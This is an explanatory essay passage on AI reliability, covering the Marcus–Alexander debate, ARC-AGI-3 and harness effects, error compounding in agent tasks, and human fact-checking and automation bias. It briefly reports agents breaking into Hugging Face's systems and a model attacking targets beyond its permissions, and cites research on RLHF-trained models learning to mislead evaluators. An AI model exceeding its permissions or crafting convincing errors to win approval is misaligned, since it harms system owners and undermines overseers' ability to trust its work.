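DeepMind released only about a fifth of the questions, which makes it harder for developers to train on the rest. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the benchmark over six months, and invites the public to submit, by 15 December, new everyday questions that models still get wrong. A contest like this draws on many more people's experience than a team of testers could. But the benchmark accepts only questions whose answers can be graded objectively, so it would have excluded both the goblins and the flattery.

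## Do many separate fixes make a model more reliable in new situations?

Developers have patched failures like these for years, and Google's contest will give them more to patch. People have long disagreed about whether many patches make a model better able to handle situations nobody has patched. In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about this online.

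### Marcus, Davis and Alexander

Marcus and Davis regularly found simple questions that language models got wrong. Alexander pointed out that the next model usually got many of them right. He described a cycle in which critics find a trivial task that a new model fails and declare that it needs true intelligence. A bigger model of the same sort then succeeds, and the critics look for a slightly harder task. He thought nobody had shown that this progress would stop short of human ability.

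In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change". He thought both models lacked an internal model of the world, meaning a representation of objects, people and causes that a system can use to predict what will happen next. In his view, more training text only gave them more patterns of words to match. He added that OpenAI kept its training data secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it included his and Davis's own examples.

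Much of the argument was about tests that Marcus and Davis had designed in August 2020. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 of them. Most gave GPT-3 the beginning of a story to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. In GPT-3's continuation, the host saws the door in half and removes the top.

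Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but warned that these totals were "essentially meaningless". They had written the questions to be difficult. They had also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every question it answered sensibly, without recording how many. The list also contains near-duplicates. The tests show that GPT-3 could make these mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how often it did.

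GPT-3 gave a reasonable answer in 45% of the tests, even though a version of the same model had already failed these questions in the game. Chance and the model's settings probably explain some of these successes. When the juice contained bleach instead of grape juice, one setting led GPT-3 to write that the drinker ended up in hospital, and another led it to write that the drink tasted fine.

Alexander took six questions that the original GPT-3 had failed and tried them on a newer version, which got four clearly right. Davis objected that retesting only the failures can't show whether other answers have become worse. When he ran the full set, he found fewer absurd answers and some corrected ones, but also some new errors. The overall improvement was much smaller than Alexander's six questions had suggested.

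### A bet that could not settle the argument

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus offered Alexander a bet about it. Marcus predicted that he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failures within a day, including failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. The bet depended on OpenAI giving them unrestricted access and on GPT-4 having basically the same design as GPT-3, with more data. Alexander declined because he expected Marcus and Davis to succeed.

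The bet would have shown very little about how reliable GPT-4 was. Suppose GPT-4 answered 98% of such questions correctly, and Marcus and Davis could try 300 in a day. They would find about six failures by picking questions at random, and more by picking them skilfully. If GPT-4 answered only 90% correctly, they would find about 30 at random. Marcus could have won in both cases, although GPT-4 would make five times as many errors in the second.

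A better test would measure the error rate on questions that people wrote without seeing which ones the model failed. Alexander made a forecast closer to this, giving a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example by doing better than a ten-year-old.

Later results support him on the error rate. The best models now correctly answer nearly all the everyday questions in *Humanity's First Exam* on a single try. But Marcus was right that people would keep finding simple failures. Models that could solve the car wash question often failed the one about new tyres, and models made similar errors on the altered riddles and puzzles.

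Marcus's doubts about size alone have also held up fairly well. Today's leading models are larger than GPT-3, but developers have also trained them to reason at length before they answer. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the latest models without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019. Yet the models that now solve those puzzles descend from GPT-3, as Alexander expected, and did not need the hand-built symbolic systems that Marcus recommended.

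### A company that saw no progress

A similar disagreement arose in 2025 over whether better benchmark scores meant more useful models. Dean Valentine co-founded a company whose AI tool searches large codebases for vulnerabilities, faults that an attacker could exploit. In March, Valentine reported in *On Recent AI Model Progress* (2025) that the tool had improved greatly when the company switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Two later Claude models brought small gains, but no other new model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference.

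Founders of other AI companies had told Valentine similar stories about their own fields. He concluded that the gains developers reported were "not reflective of economic usefulness or generality". He suspected that some developers had trained on test answers, but thought this was only part of the explanation. Most benchmarks consisted of short, self-contained questions, whereas his tool had to navigate a large codebase and work out what the programmers had meant to protect. The models also kept reporting harmless code as potentially dangerous, even when instructed to report only problems that affected a live service. He thought developers had trained them to sound clever in conversation.

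His account is useful because the company had a financial interest in finding better models. But it is one company's experience with an unpublished benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun to saturate that benchmark, which left later models less room to improve. A tool built around one model also may not get the best results from another.

When a reader later asked Valentine whether his experience had changed since the release of Claude Opus 4.5, he replied that it was "completely different" and called the vulnerabilities his company was finding with OpenAI's newest Codex models "crazy".

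Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Alden (2026), in *A flood of useful security reports*, recalls that Google's security researchers found in 2024 that models needed a lot of structure and guidance even on small benchmark problems. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found real vulnerabilities in important open-source software, including the Linux kernel, with far less help.

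The research group Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. Microsoft fixed about 570 vulnerabilities in its monthly update for July, 620 in August and 972 in September, each a record at the time, according to Schneier's *Microsoft's Patching* (2026). These counts also depend on how many people are searching and how much they spend, so they can't measure how much the models improved. But together with the reports from people who use the models, they make it hard to argue that the models improved only on benchmarks.

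Finding vulnerabilities may be an unusually favourable case. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher quoted by Willison (2026), calls it perhaps the software problem best suited to language models. Models can learn from a huge public record of past vulnerabilities, and they can run an attack to see whether it works. *ARC-AGI-3* gives almost the same two conditions for success with reasoning models: enough knowledge of the field in the underlying model, and exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Ptacek also notes that AI companies have the money to develop this skill deliberately.

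Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but that the model found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. Some of the bugs it found had gone undetected for years in heavily tested software, so it could not simply have remembered them. The model seems to have applied familiar methods to new cases, which is much more than repeating a collection of repaired examples. But this result doesn't show how well the model would do in a field with few past examples and no quick way to check an answer.

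### Games that nobody has explained

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark introduced in the paper, is designed to test how models handle unfamiliar situations. It consists of small, turn-based puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The games use no words, numbers or cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go".

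The designers tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. They checked whether one program could solve two of the games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. They also had a program play each game at random for up to a million steps, to ensure that a player could not complete any level after the first by luck alone.

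People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. The score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people needed, so a model that tries everything until something works scores badly. In March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on hidden games under the same standard conditions.

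The same report gives Astra a score of 99.9% in a different *harness*. A harness is the software that shows a model each position, passes on its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can still use. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them.

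A model's harness can make a large difference to its score even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Preserving the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

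TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Part of that difference is due to the harness, so the fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, still a very large improvement. However, the 99.9% may be more informative for a customer, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

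ARC Prize also ran Astra with different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning mostly helped in the Standard harness, although Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. In the Provider Adapter harness, the amount of reasoning made little difference. Being able to build on earlier work in the game seems to have helped more than thinking longer about each move.

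Astra's notes are evidence against Marcus's claim that language models have no model of the world. ARC Prize reports that Astra invented a shorthand for recording where objects were, which rules governed them and what it planned to do. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also needed fewer moves on 96% of levels than the typical person who completed the level. At least in these games, then, a language model can build a working model of an unfamiliar world and use it to plan.

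But these worlds are small. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the real world's complexity. It considers Astra a major advance but does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

### Could practice explain the scores?

A model can also do well on a hidden puzzle because it has practised on thousands of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could give a model this practice for the two earlier benchmarks in the series, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A model writes new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of examples, enough that the hidden puzzles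 are no longer very different from the training data.

The foundation believes something like this happened with leading models, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours the benchmark assigns to those numbers. The model had received the puzzle as a grid of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. It had evidently seen such puzzles in training, although one passage can't show how many or how much they helped.

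The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) similarly suggests that the leading scores may come mostly from synthetic training data rather than true reasoning. It can't establish how much of the success came from such data, because the developers keep their training data secret. It also reports lower scores on more complex puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think fell from 96.0% on the first benchmark to 84.6% on the second, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 93.0% to 68.8%.

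The foundation therefore recommends that ARC-AGI-3's hidden tests differ from any published examples. Memorised solutions would then be useless, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games in which the player has to discover the rules. ARC Prize does not report whether OpenAI did this with Astra. If it did, Astra may have learned a general skill for exploring unfamiliar games, or its training may have covered most of the mechanics that the designers were likely to think of.

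### Three explanations of a broad gain

There are at least three ways a model can improve on cases its developer never patched. Suppose the engineer at the refund shop finds that her chatbot now also gives correct deadlines for cancelling a subscription, which requires 45 days' notice.

- *Coverage.* The new training data included cancellation deadlines or something very close to them, perhaps without her knowledge.
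- *Transfer.* Refund examples taught the chatbot to count days across months, and it applies this skill to cancellations.
- *Better reasoning at the time of use.* The chatbot now writes out the calendar and checks its answer before replying, so it can solve a problem that it would get wrong if it answered at once.

Coverage, transfer and better reasoning all help the customer who asks about cancellation, but they differ in what else they help with. A gain from coverage will be limited to the kinds of cases in the examples. Transfer should extend to other tasks that need the same skill, such as questions about warranty periods. Better reasoning should help with many sorts of problem, but only when the chatbot has enough time and information, and a cheap, fast version may lack it.

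An experiment could separate these explanations. Suppose a developer sorts known failures into 40 kinds, chooses 30 at random to patch, and keeps examples of the other ten out of the new training data. She then tests the model on the ten unpatched kinds twice, first requiring an immediate answer and then allowing it to reason. The table gives invented error rates for these ten kinds.

| Version of the model | Immediate answer | Time to reason |
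|---|---|---|
| Before the patches | 20% | 12% |
| After, if only coverage improved | 20% | 12% |
| After, if skills transferred | 10% | 6% |
| After, if only reasoning improved | 20% | 4% |

Testing only the patched kinds would not distinguish the explanations, because those kinds would improve under all of them. The random choice also matters, because a developer who picks the ten kinds herself may leave out the hardest ones or ones that closely resemble the patched kinds. Real results would probably show a mixture of the explanations. Reasoning is partly a skill learned in training, so a habit of checking dates could transfer from refunds to cancellations and still appear only when the model has time to use it.

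Outsiders can run only part of this experiment on a commercial model, because they can change how much it reasons, as ARC Prize did, but can't retrain it with a subject removed from the training data. Astra's results therefore give some support to the explanation that it relied on reasoning and memory at the time of use, but they don't rule out practice on similar games. Its 96.7% result with no reasoning effort has at least two possible explanations. The model may learn from the moves it has seen without writing out much reasoning, or training may have made the games familiar enough that it had little to work out.

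In experiments on smaller changes, improvements sometimes carried over to new situations and sometimes did not. Anthropic's training on advice with principled reasons improved behaviour in situations unlike the examples, but the small models that learned calendar problems from generated questions did far worse on realistic ones. The number of patches is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will behave in new situations. A model may learn more from fifty examples that require the underlying skill than from a thousand that it can solve with one shortcut.

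### Fewer errors, but stranger ones

A model can make far fewer errors overall without improving in unusual situations. Suppose 95% of requests are ordinary and 5% are unusual. The old model fails on 10% of ordinary requests and 20% of unusual ones. A new model fails on 0.5% of ordinary requests but still fails on 20% of unusual ones.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on ordinary requests, per 10,000 requests | 950 | 47.5 |
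| Failures on unusual requests, per 10,000 requests | 100 | 100 |
| Overall error rate | 10.5% | about 1.5% |
| Share of failures that come from unusual requests | about 10% | about 68% |

The new model is much better, and Alexander could fairly cite the overall rate as progress. Marcus could just as fairly cite the remaining failures, most of which now come from situations that users have little experience with. These errors will seem more surprising than before because the model handles almost everything else so well. People who judge the model by its strangest mistakes will underestimate its progress, but unusual requests are still as risky as ever, which the average does not show.

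### Harder tasks can cancel the gain

People also give better models harder work, and small risks add up over the steps of a task, just as they do over many prompts. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, an old model with a 1% error rate per step would fail a ten-step task 9.6% of the time. A new model with a 0.1% error rate would fail the same task only 1% of the time. But if people use the new model for 200-step tasks, it would fail 18.1% of them, almost twice the old model's failure rate on ten-step tasks, even though each step is a tenth as likely to go wrong.

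Agents can sometimes notice their own mistakes. If the new model repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes before they did any harm, its failure rate on the 200-step tasks would fall to about 2%. The calculation also treats errors as independent, but a misunderstanding at the start can spoil every later step.

Failures can also do more harm when a model can take actions. A chatbot that misunderstands a question about deleting files gives bad advice, but an agent with access to the files may delete them. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked targets outside its permission 48% of the time, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement on a serious failure, but OpenAI based the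 test on a known incident, so the result is weaker evidence about other ways an agent might exceed its instructions.

An owner who moves from ten-step tasks to 200-step tasks may still gain from the new model, despite seeing more failures than before, because the old model would have failed about 87% of the longer tasks. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failed task does and whether anyone can undo it. An owner who can't accept an 18% failure rate on the longer tasks can limit the new model to ten-step tasks, where it fails about a tenth as often as the old one did.

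## How many of the remaining errors can human fact-checking catch?

An owner who can't accept the failure rate of the longer tasks can also have a person check the model's work before anyone relies on it. In experiments, people have caught from about a fifth to nearly nine tenths of the errors.

### What a checker does

In the summer of 2026, fact-checkers at Full Fact, a UK charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The charity published the results that October in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. One question was how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. On 4 August, Gemini answered 12,210, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news article about the report. Checking an answer like this takes four steps.

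1. Pick out the claims. This answer makes only one, a total for January to June. A long answer can make dozens, and some may only be implied.
2. Find an independent source for each claim, in this case the official arrival figures. A second chatbot is a poor substitute because it may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.
3. Compare the claim with the source. Gemini had taken the total reported as of 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the people who arrived on 1 August. A checker who only redid the sum would have approved it.
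4. Correct the claim or withhold it. If no source settles the matter, the checker removes the claim or marks it as unconfirmed.

Checking a chatbot's answer against official figures can reveal an error, such as a date range that is wrong by one day, even if no one predicted the error or knows its cause. The checker can also report exactly what is wrong, unlike the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off before its release but did not identify the problem.

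Fact-checking fails when no source is available, as with a photo that appeared an hour ago or a claim about someone's private records. It is also impractical for long outputs. If an answer contains 50 claims and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. At three minutes per claim, checking them all would take two and a half hours. The Open Data Institute used more than 22,000 prompts to compare chatbots' answers about public services with official sources, and found that the answers often buried key facts in lengthy text, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

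In expert subjects, a reader may not know enough to suspect an error. One small model in that study claimed that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate always requires a court order. The claim sounds plausible, so a parent could easily start legal proceedings without checking it.

Checking can also come too late. If an agent deletes the wrong files at night, the person who reads its log in the morning can report the failure but may be unable to undo it. Someone has to approve actions like this before the agent takes them.

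### Asking chatbots before and after a fact check

Full Fact had already tested how chatbots handle false claims spreading online. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question, of the kind a reader might ask, about each claim they were investigating. They put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their article, and again afterwards. In the first five months, Full Fact counted 39 major errors.

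Many of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted as real an AI-generated image of a cabin window from a Ryanair flight. Grok mistook a clip of a fire near Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Other errors were only loosely connected to the question. When the reporters asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly found no such reports. It then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

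The second round of questions had mixed results.

| Subject of the false claim | After Full Fact published its article |
|---|---|
| Ryanair window image | All the models that had been wrong gave correct answers |
| Campaign video mistaken for an election celebration | All the models that had been wrong gave correct answers |
| AI image of Jewish charity ambulances on fire | Grok and one Gemini model gave correct answers and referred to the article |
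| AI image of Earth from the Artemis II mission | Grok and one Gemini model gave correct answers, but two other Gemini models were still wrong |
| Quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani | Grok dropped the false quotation, then claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor |

A correction like this patches one claim. A chatbot that finds the article through a web search can repeat its verdict without having become any better at recognising fake images. To test whether the models had improved, Full Fact would have to show them a new fake that no one had yet debunked. Its list of errors gives little reason for optimism, since it includes many separate cases in which a model accepted an AI-generated or mislabelled image as real. Grok's corrected answer about Mamdani also contained an error that the old one did not, which is the kind of problem developers run regression tests to catch.

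Full Fact had no comparison group of claims that it checked but did not publish, so some of the corrections may have been due to chance or to other news coverage. The cases where a chatbot cited the article are the most convincing. Microsoft described a similar sequence after Copilot repeated a false accusation against a Texas election candidate in late October. The company said that reliable information was scarce at first and that Copilot later labelled the claim as fabricated, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. Such corrections therefore depend on someone else checking the claim, and people who ask while a story is breaking get the uncorrected answer.

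We can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors because Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers. It also chose false claims that were already circulating, which are harder than ordinary questions. OpenAI objected that the reporters had used an interface for developers instead of the consumer version of ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, although Full Fact says one of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, belonged to Google's most recent generation. Google also retested the claims on the Gemini website and reported that the answers "consistently debunked" them. But it did so after Full Fact contacted it, when fact checks were already online, so the retest can't show what the website would have answered earlier.

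People may also keep repeating a claim after a fact-check is published. Full Fact's *Andy Burnham repeats two incorrect claims during PMQs* (2026) reports that in December the UK's prime minister made two inaccurate statements in Parliament that the charity had already checked, about economic growth and asylum hotels.

### The same question on different days

The chatbots did considerably better in the October report, which used ordinary questions about facts and public policy, such as whether voters need identification. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive subjects. Full Fact scored the answers for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes giving balanced information on democratic questions.

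The chatbots repeatedly gave outdated information. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025, TRT Haber reports. Several chatbots also presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations.

Several models were asked when England last won a major football trophy. On some days they correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and on other days they answered 2022. A person who checks such an answer once and finds it right therefore learns little about whether the model will answer correctly the next day.

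Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thinks the main problem is that outdated answers sound as confident as correct ones. The report covers only 22 questions, mostly about the UK, so it can't provide a general error rate. But Full Fact asked them every day, so it could detect inconsistencies that a single test would miss.

### How common the errors are, and who skips the check

Larger studies give very different error rates, partly because they count different things. In a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found a significant problem in 45%, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). Sourcing was a problem in 31%, factual accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%. The share of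 answers with any problem, including minor ones, was 81%, according to MLex's *AI chatbots significantly wrong on news almost half the time*. The study used the free 2025 versions, so current products may do better.

In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions about the US midterm elections and found a clear factual error in 5.1% of the answers, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The start-up Forum AI reported at least one factual error in nearly 40% of election answers. The two groups asked different questions, and in an earlier study Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers. The roughly eightfold difference is a reason to check how any published error rate defines an error.

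The breakdown is more useful than the total for deciding what to check. Among answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could make someone miss a deadline or a required step. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may not have been active in the interface the researchers used, but the researchers said a separate comparison with the web version had given similar results. A voter could catch this error in a few minutes on an official website, but she would have to check before the real deadline.

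People sometimes skip even easy checks. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said it was. A legal database would have been an independent source. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court dealt with material invented by AI. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025. The count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI, and the database includes only inventions that somebody caught. The cases do show that people may skip a check even when it is easy, well known and professionally required. Some of these people were representing themselves and may not have known where to look, but others were lawyers, who should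 have known.

### How often people notice

Researchers measure detection by planting errors and counting how many get through. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors, so the physicians dealt with only about 25% to 35% of them. The sample is small, but these were experts reading short texts in their own field.

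Human review can also work very well. *For the record*, a review paper on voice technology in healthcare, reports that it cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. Speech recognition makes different errors from a chatbot, such as garbled words that look wrong on the page. A doctor checking notes of her own consultation may also remember what the patient told her, which gives her an independent source that the physicians in the Biro study lacked.

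*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed experiment with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer and citations and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the assistant's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

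The most relevant cases for fact-checking are the 48 in which the physician was right and the assistant was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them, or 64.6%. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random. The wrong answers that seemed to have support may also have been more plausible, and so harder for physicians to reject even without citations. Still, careful checkers are supposed to read the sources, and here the physicians who did so often accepted a mistake. A citation can be about the right disease and still not support the particular answer.

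#### Time and expertise

Experience helps people catch errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review reports the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

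| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment used no AI system, so it measures how people respond to advice they think comes from one. The ten correct suggestions at the start probably mattered, because early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

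The evidence on time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated, with AI advice, the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the proportion was above 25%. That share was about the same with and without time pressure, but the paper reports that the resulting estimates were further from the truth when the experts had to hurry. The 560 assessments include some where the advice was right, so the 7% doesn't mean that the experts resisted wrong advice 93% of the time.

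#### Explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations help people check facts. They had 80 people judge factual claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy was similar with both, and the explanations were quicker to read. But when an explanation was wrong, people relied on it too much. Giving them arguments for both sides of each claim reduced this over-reliance, but was not significantly better overall than giving them the Wikipedia passages.

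Training models on human approval can make their errors harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to produce answers that people would approve of, then gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming tasks. These were older models, but developers still use human approval as a reward.

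Whether explanations help seems to depend on how much work they save the checker. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with solving the task alone. A proof with numbered steps may be that easy to check, but a fluent paragraph about a rare disease probably isn't. *Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Deciding first can't be a complete solution, since the dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues did so and still gave up a third of their right answers when the assistant wrongly disagreed.

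Readers can miss even a model's warning that a statement is false. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) had crowdworkers rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response to them. It found that most of the ways models objected did not reliably convey to readers that the statement was false, for example because the response mixed the objection with agreement.

### How fewer errors can lead to less checking

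The number of errors that remain depends on both the model and the checker. If a share *e* of the answers is wrong and the checker catches a share *d* of the wrong ones, the share of errors that reaches the user is

*e* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose a firm replaces its model with one that makes half as many errors, and its staff respond by checking less carefully.

| Per 10,000 answers | Old model | New model |
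|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 (4%) | 200 (2%) |
| Share that the checker catches | 60% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 240 | 40 |
| Errors that reach users | 160 (1.6%) | 160 (1.6%) |

The users gain nothing from the better model. They would be worse off than before if the checker caught fewer than 20% of the new model's errors. If she kept catching 60%, only 80 errors would reach them.

The checker would have trouble noticing this. She found an error in about one out of 42 of the old model's answers and finds one in 250 of the new model's. The new model seems six times better to her, although it is only twice as good, so checking even less looks reasonable.

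Automation bias can cancel the benefit of a patch. It leads to *errors of commission*, in which people follow wrong advice, and *errors of omission*, in which they miss a problem because the system did not point it out. In a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both over-reliance and the failure to verify to how people allocate attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), which summarises their account, adds that a language model's fluent explanations make its output seem more credible. On Parasuraman and Manzey's account, a checker with other work to do will move her attention away from a system that is nearly always right. This is often a sensible use of her time, so the habit is hard to train away.

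Surveys fit this pattern. BBC research quoted by Status-Q (2025) found that just over a third of UK adults say they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that one in nine of those who use AI for facts every day say they have never seen it invent something. Some may have been lucky or asked only easy questions, but others may never have checked an answer. Among people who use AI to find facts, 35% of those who rarely or never notice AI inventing things give chatbots a trust score of at least 6 out of 10, compared with 21% of those who often notice it.

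*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that helps with referrals from primary care to specialists. A classifier could barely distinguish doctors' notes from consultations with and without PreA, which the researchers regard as strong evidence against direct copying. The result suggests that experiments with planted errors may exaggerate how readily people in some workplaces adopt what a model writes. It doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors noticed, because the trial compared the notes and planted no errors.

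The drop from 60% to 20% is therefore an assumption, not a forecast. A firm can measure its own figure by slipping known errors into the checker's work, as Biro and colleagues did, and can repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### What to check when nobody can check everything

Checking AI drafts takes time that AI was supposed to save. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, researchers at New York University found that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply to a patient, but reviewing the drafts might offset this in the long run. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which concluded that editing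 a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch.

This invented example compares four ways of spending a checker's time. A model gives 10,000 answers a month, of which 200 are wrong. A careful check takes six minutes and catches 90% of errors. For the last row, a second AI model flags 1,500 answers, including 120 of the 200 wrong ones.

| Method | Answers checked | Hours of work | Errors caught | Errors left |
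|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 10,000 | 1,000 | 180 | 20 |
| Random sample | 500 | 50 | 9 | 191 |
| Review by stakes | 1,000 | 100 | 18 | 182 |
| AI-assisted checking | 1,500 | 150 | 108 | 92 |

Full review catches the most errors, but at 1,000 hours it needs about six full-time employees. Automation bias also affects full review the most, because 98 of every 100 answers are right and few people can stay alert for that long. If reviewers detected 20% of the errors, full review would catch 40. AI-assisted checking catches more than that in this example, at less than a sixth of the cost.

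Checking a random sample catches almost none of the remaining errors. The sample is meant for estimating the error rate, and the estimate would be about 2%, plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. It can also reveal failures that nobody thought to look for and that the other partial methods may miss.

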